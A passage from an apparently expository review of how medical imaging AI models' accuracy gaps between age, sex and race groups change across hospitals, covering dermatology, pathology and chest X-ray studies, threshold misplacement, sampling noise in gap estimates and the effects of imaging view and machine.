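The problem extends beyond X-rays. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and the patient's age and sex. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. They tested it on US cases it had not seen, 1,843 cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

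The table shows top-3 accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the correct condition is among the model's top three predictions, averaged over ten training runs.

| Group | United States (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| Aged 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Aged 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| Aged 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
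| Women | 89.0 | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| Men | 87.8 | 79.9 | 69.8 |

In the US data, accuracy differed by 1.05 points between the best and worst age groups, and an auditor could reasonably have called the model fair. In Colombia the difference was 12.86 points. Accuracy fell there by 6.7 points in the youngest adults and by 18.9 points in the oldest. As in the X-ray study, the new gap is the starting gap between the two groups (0.7 points) plus the difference in their losses (12.2 points), which gives 12.9 points. In Australia and New Zealand, accuracy fell by only one point in the youngest adults and by almost 22 points in the oldest.

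The oldest group had 194 test cases in the US and 226 in Colombia, so its result in each country is uncertain by about five or six points, which is much less than the fall.

Other gaps in the same model barely changed. Women did 1.2 points better than men in the US and 0.8 points worse in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues found that the largest difference between skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, though there were few patients with the darkest skin. An audit of only sex or skin type would have missed the age gap. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the model mistook a serious condition for a harmless one.

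Gaps can also change when a model moves between units of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a second model on the records of 17,641 patients in general intensive care units at the Boston hospital, to predict who would stay longer than three days. When they tested it on 10,442 patients in the hospital's cardiac units, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but which age groups the model performed well for changed. For example, it performed poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but well for that age group in the cardiac units.

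### Several things change at once

Schrouff and colleagues wanted to know what had changed between the US and Colombia, because different changes call for different remedies. A simple comparison of the patients' skin conditions can mislead. If the Colombian patients are older, their conditions will differ even if people of the same age have the same conditions in both places.

The team therefore tested one thing at a time, while holding fixed whatever influences it:

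1. They compared the patients' age and sex directly.
2. They weighted the cases so that both places had the same mix of age and sex, and then compared how common each skin condition was.
3. They weighted the cases to match age, sex and condition, and then compared the images. Since images are too complex to compare pixel by pixel, they compared the output of a model trained on the US images.

These conditional-independence tests show whether the place still makes a difference once the other factors are equal. To check the method, the team compared the US data with itself, and the tests raised a false alarm in roughly 5% of cases, as expected. The team then deliberately removed some of the younger acne patients, and the tests detected that change without reporting any change in the images.

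Patient ages, the frequency of some skin conditions and the images all differed between the US and Colombia. The median patient was 40 years old in the US and 44 in Colombia, and the balance of the sexes was similar. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency. As an example of the difference in images, older women with a common harmless growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia, although this comparison covers only 61 and 18 cases.

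A different mix of conditions could not explain the whole age gap, because even for that same growth, accuracy increased with age in Colombia but not in the US.

In the intensive care data, the patients' demographics, existing illnesses and treatments differed between the units. After adjusting for these, the team found no significant difference in laboratory results, vital signs or how often patients had long stays. They caution that such tests can detect a difference but can't prove there is none, especially in small samples.

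### Pathology slides

Vaidya and colleagues (2024) studied models that classify cancers from microscope slides of tissue. According to *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, they trained the models on two public collections in which most patients are white. They then tested the models on slides from more than 4,300 cancer patients, some from Mass General Brigham and some from one of the public collections.

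The models were right more often for white patients than for Black patients. The difference was 3.7% for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16% for a gene mutation in brain tumours that affects the choice of treatment. All these patients already had a cancer diagnosis, so the errors were wrong classifications, not missed cancers.

The test patients came from both the source data and an outside hospital, and the press release does not give a separate gap for the source data. The result therefore shows that models can do worse for Black patients in a test that includes an outside hospital, but not that the gap grew when the models were moved. Some groups were also small. The lack of Black patients in the training data could have caused the gap even without a move.

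### How two hospitals can differ for one group

The chest X-ray collections also differ in many ways at once. Yang and colleagues compared how common each label was and what the images looked like, both overall and within each group. They found statistically significant differences in every kind of comparison, affecting most groups. But in collections this large, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so these tests cannot be used to identify which difference caused a gap.

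Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, offer a way to sort the possible causes. They divide what a model can see in an image into signs of the disease and signs of the patient's group, such as body shape. In a dataset without bias, the group signs add nothing once the disease signs are known:

P(label | disease signs, group signs) = P(label | disease signs)

A dataset breaks this rule if group membership is linked to how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people label it. Jones and colleagues call these prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) illustrates all three with chest X-rays of men and women.

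Disease may be more prevalent among men than among women in the training data, because of biology, the local population or unequal care in the past. The model can then learn to treat signs of a female body as weak evidence of health. At a hospital where women are sick as often as men, this would lead it to miss more sick women.

The gap can change if one group's disease looks different in images at the new hospital. Doctors may diagnose one group later, so its disease looks more severe. For example, women at the source hospital may arrive with large pleural effusions, while women at the target hospital arrive earlier with small ones. The model has seen few small effusions in women and may miss them. Equipment can also make images differ if one group is more often examined on a particular machine.

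Doctors or software may apply different criteria to different groups when labeling images. If radiologists at one hospital mention minor changes in men's reports but leave them out of women's, "No Finding" means something different for each sex there. Moving the model then changes the measured gap in two ways, because the model learned from one hospital's labels and researchers measure its errors against the other's.

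These disparities are differences between groups within one dataset. Moving a model to another hospital changes the gap when the disparities differ between the two hospitals. A new X-ray machine that makes disease equally hard to see in everyone would raise the miss rate for both sexes and could leave the gap unchanged.

Schrouff and colleagues show that equalized odds must carry over to a new hospital if, within each group, patients with the same true label have the same distribution of images at both hospitals. A model with a fixed threshold then keeps its error rates for each group, so the gap cannot change. The share of sick patients can differ between the hospitals without affecting the gap, because the underdiagnosis rate is calculated only among sick patients.

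This condition is hard to meet for "No Finding" because "sick" covers many diseases. If sick women at the new hospital more often have lung lesions and sick men more often have effusions, the images of sick women change as a group, even if each disease looks the same as before.

Whether a model should ignore such a difference depends on where it comes from. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so Jones and colleagues argue that a model reading brain scans should use it. But if patients of one race rarely reach a dermatology clinic, the frequency of skin cancer in the clinic's data partly reflects who got an appointment. As a rule of thumb, they suggest imagining the model in a setting without the unfairness and asking whether the link between the trait and the disease would remain.

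Researchers cannot answer that question from the data alone. Jones and colleagues pair each fair example with an unfair one whose causal structure looks the same in the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) extends the point to any training set, for which researchers can always construct opposing causal explanations that fit equally well. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know how each hospital refers, scans and diagnoses its patients, but the public X-ray collections include little of that information.

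## Is the model worse at seeing disease in these patients, or is the threshold misplaced?

A model can miss more disease in one group of patients because it is worse at telling that group's sick patients from its healthy ones, in which case the group needs a better model. But the model may tell them apart as well as it does in other groups and still miss more disease because the shared threshold is misplaced for this group. A hospital could correct that by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

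For race, most of the evidence suggests that the threshold is misplaced. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a difference in how well a model ranks patients is much harder to detect than a difference in false alarms.

### Two score curves and one threshold

Suppose a model gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for pleural effusion and flags any that scores above a threshold of 50. Within each group of patients, the scores of X-rays without an effusion form a bell curve, and the scores of those with an effusion form another further to the right. Every curve has a standard deviation of 10. The distance between a group's two curves determines the AUROC, and their positions relative to the threshold determine the error rates.

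| Group | Average score without effusion | Average score with effusion | AUROC | False alarms per 100 without effusion | Effusions found per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 0.92 | 16 | 84 |
| B | 35 | 55 | 0.92 | 7 | 69 |
| C | 40 | 52 | 0.80 | 16 | 58 |

Both of group B's curves lie five points lower than group A's. The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it misses 31 of every 100 effusions in group B and 16 in group A. Lowering group B's threshold to 45 would make the two groups' error rates identical. No threshold can do that for group C, whose curves overlap more. To find 84 of every 100 effusions in group C, the hospital would have to lower the threshold so far that the model falsely flagged 42 of every 100 patients without an effusion.

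Group B also has the fewest false alarms, so a low false-positive rate on a disease label does not mean that a model serves a group well.

### "No Finding" in Black and white patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real data (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023). They trained a DenseNet-121 on Boston images and set each label's threshold to give a 20% false-positive rate over all test patients.

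| Group | "No Finding" AUROC | Sick patients called healthy | Healthy patients cleared | Effusion AUROC | False alarms for effusion | Effusions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.85 | 19% | 75% | 0.89 | 22% | 84% |
| Black | 0.85 | 25% | 80% | 0.91 | 15% | 79% |

For both labels, the model was more likely to call Black patients healthy. It wrongly called more of the sick patients healthy and correctly recognised more of the healthy ones. It also missed more effusions but raised fewer false alarms. Its AUROC was the same or slightly higher for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues concluded that most such differences mean the model performs differently on a group, not worse.

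They make one exception, for effusions in Black patients at Stanford. On a test set balanced for race, age and disease prevalence, the AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. But they balanced the set by drawing the same images repeatedly, which adds no new patients. On the original test set, Black and white patients both had an AUROC of 0.86, so the exception is uncertain.

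Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, also compared Black and white patients in Boston. Their models missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients but gave them fewer false alarms, with no significant difference in AUROC or calibration error. They point out that deciding which group is worse off requires weighing the harm of each error. In triage, missing disease does more harm than a false alarm, so this pattern puts Black patients at a disadvantage even though the models distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

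Sutariya and Petersen (2025) reproduced the result with one image per patient in their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups. In their Boston test set, the specificity of "No Finding" (the share of sick patients whom the model does not call healthy) differed significantly between race groups, but the AUROC did not. The curves showing the trade-off between the two kinds of error were similar for Black and white patients, but the shared threshold put the two groups at different points on them.

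That test set had only 1,757 images, with about 35 healthy and 300 sick patients from each race group. Specificity depends only on the sick patients, so it is fairly precise. The AUROC depends on both, and with so few healthy patients it is uncertain by about ±0.09, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in ranking. The larger test by Glocker and colleagues is better evidence, since it puts the "No Finding" AUROC for Black patients between 0.84 and 0.86.

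Glocker and colleagues also tested a Boston-trained and a Stanford-trained model on the same Boston images, with each model's threshold set to give the same overall false-positive rate. Both models classified 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick white patients as healthy. By sex, they classified 21% of sick women and 19% of sick men as healthy. The gaps on the Boston images therefore did not depend on which of the two hospitals the model was trained at. This suggests that moving the model did not create all of the sex gap that Yang and colleagues found when they tested a Stanford model in Boston, although the two studies used different models and test patients.

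### How large a gap does chance produce?

Sampling noise pushes up the measured gap between the best and worst groups, because it can't be negative. Suppose a model falsely flags exactly 20% of the patients in every group, and auditors test 500 patients per group. On average, they will measure a gap of about 2 percentage points with two groups, 3.7 with four and 5.5 with ten.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summaries of group differences all have this upward bias. For the variance between groups, they derived its exact size:

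expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

The last term is sampling noise, which grows as the groups get smaller. Bootstrapping, or redrawing the test data many times to see how much a result varies, does not remove the bias, because redrawing a noisy sample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was equally accurate for 100 groups. Across 1,000 runs, none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance, which was zero.

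Lotfinia and colleagues deal with this by recentring. They resample the test patients 1,000 times. In each sample, they subtract each group's rate on the full test set from its rate in the sample, then subtract the lowest of these differences from the highest. This gives the gaps that sampling alone produces, which they compare with the observed gap.

They also redraw whole patients, each with all of their X-rays, because a model that mistakes an old scar for a lesion on one X-ray will probably do so on the patient's next one. The Boston test set has 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four per patient. If all four X-rays always got the same answer, the effective sample size would be a quarter of the number of images, and the gap expected by chance would be twice as large.

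The measured effect is close to that. The chance gap in false-positive rate was typically 2.10 times as large when the team resampled patients as when they treated images as independent. The ratio was 1.44 for sensitivity (the share of true cases the model finds) and 1.18 for AUROC.

To see how much this matters, they shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A sound test should give a significant result about 5% of the time on such data. For false-positive rates, redrawing patients gave one in 5.2% of tests, while counting images gave one in 52%. An auditor who counts images could therefore find a significant difference in false alarms between groups when the difference is only chance.

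Lotfinia and colleagues then applied an approximate version of the test, with a correction for repeated images, to the gaps that Glocker and colleagues had published. The underdiagnosis gap for "No Finding" across white, Black and Asian patients was 8 points in Boston, against 2.4 expected by chance, and remained significant. At Stanford the gap was 3 points against 2.1, so chance could explain it.

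### The test on 133 models

These results come from a few networks and one or two labels. To see whether they hold more generally, Lotfinia and colleagues tested 133 models built on 13 public encoders, using 702,206 images from ten datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinas. Of these models, 117 classified chest X-rays for 13 findings. For each one, the team trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features and chose the threshold at which it detected 80% of the true cases in a validation set. They used that threshold for every patient at every hospital.

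The table gives the median gap between the best and worst racial groups, with the gap expected by chance in brackets. False alarms are per 100 X-rays without the finding.

| Test patients | Gap in AUROC | Models with a significant AUROC gap | Gap in false alarms | Models with a significant false-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 0.059 (0.035) | 40 of 117 | 21 (3) | 117 of 117 |
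| MIMIC-CXR only | 0.060 (0.046) | 0 of 117 | 12 (4) | 107 of 117 |
| CheXpert only | 0.034 (0.033) | 0 of 117 | 6 (3) | 54 of 117 |

Part of the pooled gap in false alarms between races comes from differences between hospitals. One pneumothorax model falsely flagged 34 of 100 Asian patients and 11 of 100 Hispanic patients, but the two groups come largely from different hospitals, so this is partly a comparison of Stanford with Boston.

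No race gap in AUROC was statistically significant within either hospital, but the typical gap in Boston was as large as in the pooled data. It lost significance there because a single hospital has fewer patients, and chance alone produces larger gaps in smaller samples. The gap shrank to the size expected by chance only at Stanford.

The study did not include the "No Finding" label, so these false positives are false alarms rather than missed disease. If the model missed disease more often in one group, that would appear as a gap in sensitivity, and the study found no significant race gap in sensitivity within either hospital. It therefore does not directly confirm Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' finding that models miss sick Black patients more often.

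There is indirect evidence that the threshold is misplaced. In 60 of the 117 Boston models, the race group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed findings, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. At Stanford the figure was 48, compared with 39 expected, a much weaker sign. The group with the fewest false alarms was usually Hispanic patients in Boston and Black patients at Stanford.

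Among X-rays without the finding from Boston patients under 40, the typical model falsely flagged 13 of 100 from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from white patients. It found 50 of 100 true cases in Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 in white patients. If the scores follow bell curves, the distance between the curves for X-rays with and without the finding is 1.13 standard deviations for Hispanic patients and 1.11 for white patients. A shifted threshold would therefore explain almost all of the difference in error rates, as with groups A and B. The calculation is rough because these figures are medians over many models and findings.

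### Sex, X-ray view and age

The sex gap in false alarms was significant in 93 of 117 models tested in Boston, 55 of 117 at Stanford, 46 of 54 in Spain, 36 of 90 in Vietnam and none of 54 at the NIH. The NIH test set has about nine images per patient, so it contains far fewer independent cases than images.

The sex gap in AUROC was significant only in Spain, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart, and they distinguished patients with the condition from those without it better among women than among men. As with race, the sex with fewer false alarms usually had more missed findings (in 102 of the 117 Boston models).

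Patients of different races or sexes may also differ in age or in the X-ray view taken. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared groups only within the same hospital, view and age band, and averaged the gaps.

| Patients compared within the same | Models with a significant race gap in false alarms | Models with a significant race gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 of 117 | 0 |
| Hospital and view | 102 of 117 | 0 |
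| Hospital and age band | 103 of 117 | 0 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 88 of 117 | 0 |

View and age cannot account for most of the race gaps in false alarms. The sex gap in false alarms also remained in 101 to 107 models, and again no AUROC gap was significant. At most 6 models had a significant race gap in sensitivity in any of these comparisons, but 28 to 43 had a significant sex gap. The models with a sex gap in sensitivity missed a different share of disease in men than in women.

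The choice of encoder made little difference. The team pretrained 22 more encoders, some on race-balanced images or on reports with demographic terms removed, and added one with random weights. Across the 299 resulting models, no race gap in AUROC was significant within either hospital. The typical gap in false alarms was 9.2 per 100 for the public encoders, 9.6 for the race-balanced ones and 9.3 for the random one. This gap therefore probably doesn't come from what an encoder learns in pretraining. It could still come from the images, the labels or the training of the final classifier.

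### What a non-significant result leaves open

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a test can find no significant gap either because there is no meaningful difference between the groups or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. To support a claim that the groups are equal, researchers should first decide how small a difference must be not to matter, then check that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin.

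Lotfinia and colleagues did not run such a test, but they report a critical value for each comparison, roughly the smallest gap that would count as significant:

critical value = average chance gap + 1.645 × standard deviation of the chance gaps

The smallest race gap in AUROC that the test could reliably detect was typically 0.082 in Boston and 0.065 at Stanford. Comparing patients within the same hospital, view and age band raised it to 0.143. Correcting for testing many models raises these values further. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 in one group and 0.80 in another would therefore usually show no significant difference. If the largest acceptable gap were 0.05, the typical Boston model could not be shown to meet that limit, because its measured gap was already 0.060.

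The team also checked how often the test catches a real difference. They shuffled the race labels, then added random noise to the smallest group's scores so that the model ranked patients in that group less accurately. The test detected a difference 25% of the time when the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the typical gap was 0.078. These trials used patients from both hospitals, and a single hospital has fewer.

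False alarm rates can be measured more precisely than sensitivity or AUROC, which depend on the few X-rays that show a given finding. This partly explains the contrast between 107 significant gaps and none. The claim that models rank patients equally well across races is best supported for "No Finding" in Black and white patients in Boston, where both groups are large. It is much less certain for rare findings and small groups.

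*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does report differences in ranking. Gupta and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on RAD-DINO features from Boston images. The differences in AUROC between races, sexes and views varied with the finding and the classifier. The most elaborate classifier had the highest overall AUROC for all eight labels. It reduced the race gap for lung lesions but had consistently larger gaps for pneumonia. Gupta and colleagues did not estimate how large a gap chance would produce, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that a model that ranks patients better overall will not necessarily have smaller gaps.

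### Age is different

Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant age gap in AUROC within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so these models' ability to rank patients with disease above those without it differed by age. They also found a significant insurance gap in AUROC in 59 models. But 81% of the X-rays of Medicare patients came from people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid, and when the team compared patients in the same age band, no insurance gap was significant.

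Zhang and colleagues found that "No Finding" models had a much lower AUROC in older patients. But in the Boston data, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the highest underdiagnosis rate in patients under 20, so poor ranking cannot explain why models miss so many sick young patients. These patients' "No Finding" scores must be high relative to the shared threshold, as one would expect in a group where most people are healthy.

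## Can differences in how images are taken open the gap?

Differences in how hospitals take X-rays can open an underdiagnosis gap even if a model treats men and women identically on every kind of image. This happens when the two sexes get different mixes of images and the model scores some kinds differently from others. There is strong evidence that models respond to the view, the machine and the hospital, but much less evidence about how much of the measured gaps this explains.

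### Views, machines and bodies

A patient who can stand usually gets a posteroanterior (PA) chest X-ray, with the chest pressed against the detector and the beam entering through the back. A patient too ill to stand gets an anteroposterior (AP) one, often from a portable machine at the bedside. The detector is then behind the back, and the beam enters through the front.

*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) describes how the two views differ. On an AP film the heart is further from the detector, so it looks larger. A patient lying down breathes in less deeply, and fluid around the lung (an effusion) spreads out behind it. The effusion can then look like a diffuse haze instead of having the curved upper edge seen in a standing patient. Lateral films, taken from the side, look different from both.

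An image also depends on the exposure, the cropping, the make of the machine, the contrast window (the range of brightness values that the software displays) and the patient's body. Breast tissue, for example, absorbs some of the radiation, which can leave the lung behind it underexposed. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), the breast shadow can hide an opacity in the lung or confuse the reader, so radiologists often examine the base of the lungs less effectively in women than in men.

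### How a mix of views becomes a gap

Suppose a model has learned that portable films mostly show sick patients, so it gives those films lower "No Finding" scores than standing films. The hospital applies one threshold to both, so the model calls 30% of sick patients with standing films healthy, but only 10% of those with portable films. These rates are the same for women and men. The table shows what happens at three hospitals, using invented numbers.

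| Hospital | Sick women with standing films | Sick men with standing films | Underdiagnosis rate, women | Underdiagnosis rate, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Target 1 | 70% | 40% | 24% | 18% | 6 points |
| Target 2 | 40% | 70% | 18% | 24% | −6 points |

The same model, with the same threshold, underdiagnoses women at one target hospital and men at the other. An audit at the source hospital would have found no gap at all. The size of the gap is a simple product:

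gap = difference in the share of standing films × difference in miss rate between views

At the first target hospital, this is 0.30 × 20 points = 6 points.

The gap can also change when the mix of views stays the same. Suppose that at both hospitals 60% of sick women and 40% of sick men have standing films. If the miss rates for the two views differ by 5 points at the source hospital, the gap between the sexes is 1 point. If the target hospital uses a portable machine that was absent from the model's training data, and the miss rates there differ by 20 points, the gap grows to 4 points.

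Setting a separate threshold for each view would remove this kind of gap. If the hospital raised the threshold for standing films and lowered it for portable ones until the model missed 20% of sick patients on each, women and men would both have a 20% underdiagnosis rate whatever their mix of views. The hospital would not need to know anyone's sex or race. But if the model ranks patients less well on portable films, those patients would get more false alarms than patients with standing films.

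### How much view matters in real collections

In the Stanford data, imaging view makes a larger difference than sex. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a cardiomegaly detection model on 178,684 Stanford images and tested it on 22,281 others, using one threshold for everyone.

| Test images | Cases found | False alarms | AUROC |
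|---|---|---|---|
| PA view | 59% | 7% | 0.90 |
| AP view | 46% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Men | 48% | 6% | 0.86 |
| Women | 46% | 7% | 0.85 |
| White patients | 43% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 60% | 11% | 0.86 |

The model missed more cases on AP films, the opposite of the invented example, so the direction of the effect has to be measured for each finding. The AUROC was also lower on AP films, so a separate threshold for each view could not equalize both kinds of error across views.

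These figures also limit how much of the gap view can explain. If the model found the same share of cases in Black and white patients within each view, a different mix of PA and AP films could produce a gap of at most 13 points, and only if every Black patient had a PA film and every white patient an AP film. The measured gap was 17 points. The figure for Black patients is uncertain by about 6 points, but no realistic mix of the two views would come close to explaining the gap.

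Bissoto and colleagues also used software to sort the test images into 15 clusters, based on general image features and the model's scores. The share of cases the model found ranged from 10% to 98% across clusters, and the clusters were linked more strongly to how the images were taken, such as the view, than to patients' sex or race. The method itself produces part of that range, because a cluster of images with high scores necessarily contains few missed cases. Some clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in the share of cases found, so an unrecorded factor may also matter.

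In the NIH collection, the effect of view on ranking is smaller. *CLARiTy* (2025), which describes a chest X-ray classifier, reports an average AUROC about 0.02 lower on AP films than on PA films. AUROC differed between the sexes by at most 0.003.

Hospitals differ in their mix of views. About 84% of the frontal Stanford test images that recorded a view were AP, compared with 40% in the NIH collection. Even the NIH's official test set differs from the rest of its collection, with 57% AP images. But a change in the mix opens a gap between groups only if it affects one group more than another, and the sexes at the NIH had similar mixes. By Yayan's counts, about 41% of men's images and 38% of women's were AP. With the 20-point difference in miss rates from the invented example, that would produce a gap of only about 0.6 points.

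In the example where a Stanford model was moved to Boston, the sex gap was 3.2 points. If miss rates again differ by 20 points between views, the share of standing films would have to differ by 16 points between sick women and sick men for view alone to produce that gap. That could happen at a hospital where men and women come in through different departments, but the NIH figures show no sign of it.

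### Models that recognise the hospital

Models can pick up other acquisition cues besides view. An early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image gave strong clues, but most other regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

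A second model correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable films came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The team later found that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Because pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% of portable films, against 33% in the emergency department), a model could improve its pneumonia score by recognising the machine.

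To test whether models exploit such cues, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and it was the same in men and women.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.74 | 0.73 |
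| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.90 | 0.64 |

When pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the model scored much higher at those hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana data include only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true score there, measured at 0.64, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. But the improvement at the training hospitals is enough to show that the model used the hospital as evidence of disease.

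Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to measure how much a model relies on cues like these. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys every lung, rib and heart and leaves only the number of pixels of each brightness. A model trained on shuffled Boston X-rays still reached an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.85 for one trained on intact images and 0.5 for guessing. The team estimated performance at other hospitals by subtracting the excess:

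estimated outside AUROC = source AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

For the Boston model, this gives an AUROC of about 0.72. The measured AUROC was 0.73 at Stanford and 0.76 at the NIH. The estimate was too low for a Stanford-trained model, whose AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 when it was used at another hospital.

Brightness might reflect disease or body size as well as machine settings, since fluid and fat both change it. But the models trained on shuffled images had an average AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, on shuffled images from other hospitals. A real sign of disease should have carried over better, so most of what these models learned was probably specific to the hospital where they were trained.

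Both studies show that a model's scores can depend on where and how a patient was imaged, but neither compared error rates between sexes or races. For this dependence to open a gap, the groups must also be imaged differently.

Newer networks are still sensitive to how images are taken. Gupta and colleagues predicted the view of Boston X-rays from a foundation model's features with an AUROC of at least 0.997. In brain MRI, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that performance was broadly similar across age, sex and race, and that the main differences were between makes of scanner. Most of the scans used for pretraining came from Siemens machines.

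A model that is sensitive to how images are taken does not always perform worse at another hospital. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on the Boston collection, which includes many portable films of very ill patients, on 259,361 images from outpatients at the city's veterans' hospital. For 12 of 14 labels, the AUROC did not differ significantly from that on held-out images from the source hospital. The study also found no significant differences between the two collections when it compared the same views. But the held-out images came from only 293 patients, so the comparison could have missed moderate losses. It also relied on AUROC, which can stay the same while an underdiagnosis gap opens.

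### Acquisition and race

The most direct evidence linking acquisition to underdiagnosis comes from *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024). It builds on *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022), which found that a model can predict a patient's race from an X-ray. In two widely used chest X-ray collections, Lotter found that technical parameters of how an image was taken and processed influence these predictions, partly because of biases in the original clinical data. Those parameters would carry no information about race if all race groups were imaged in the same way.

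Lotter then adjusted for the differences with a calibration method that used no demographic information, and the underdiagnosis bias shrank. Because the method ignored race, it could narrow the gap between races only by acting on something else that differed between them, which here was the way the images were taken or something closely tied to it. The gap did not necessarily close, and Lotter expects that many other factors contribute.

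Cropping and contrast seem to matter less when all the images share the same view. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained disease classifiers on only frontal images from Boston, with one image per patient. They measured how well a second classifier could recover race from the disease classifiers' features in Boston and at Stanford. The table gives the Stanford results.

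| Processing | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Black out everything outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Even out the local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Cropping removed a little of the information about race with almost no loss of accuracy, while evening out the contrast removed none. In Boston, none of the methods changed the AUROC for race by more than 0.01. Cropping also reduced the average difference in disease AUROC between races at Stanford from 0.078 to 0.068, but increased it in Boston from 0.033 to 0.035. The study did not measure missed disease at a fixed threshold, so it does not show whether cropping would reduce underdiagnosis.

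### Does female anatomy explain the sex gap?

If breast shadows made disease harder to detect, models should do worse on women at every hospital. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this on the NIH and Stanford collections. They used one frontal image per patient, trained models on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits.

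For pneumothorax, models did better on men than on women in the NIH data, even when they were trained only on women. In the Stanford data the pattern was reversed. In tests across the two collections, a large sex gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. The gap therefore seems to depend more on the test images than on the model.

In a separate experiment, Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. They concluded that factors specific to each dataset matter more than anatomy.

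This is good evidence that breast shadows are not the main cause of the differences in AUROC. It is weaker evidence about underdiagnosis, which the team did not measure. There is also some evidence that the pattern does not reverse between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that one classifier performed better on men than on women in every collection tested.

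Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, offer an explanation for the reversal in pneumothorax. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the X-ray. In both collections, the model gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax at the time. The collections differ in who has the drains:

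- At the NIH, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had one, compared with 42.8% of women. The model could more often rely on the drain in men, which would make men look easier to diagnose.
- At Stanford, the shares among patients with a pneumothorax were almost equal. But 23.0% of men without one had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so the drain would mislead the model more often in men.

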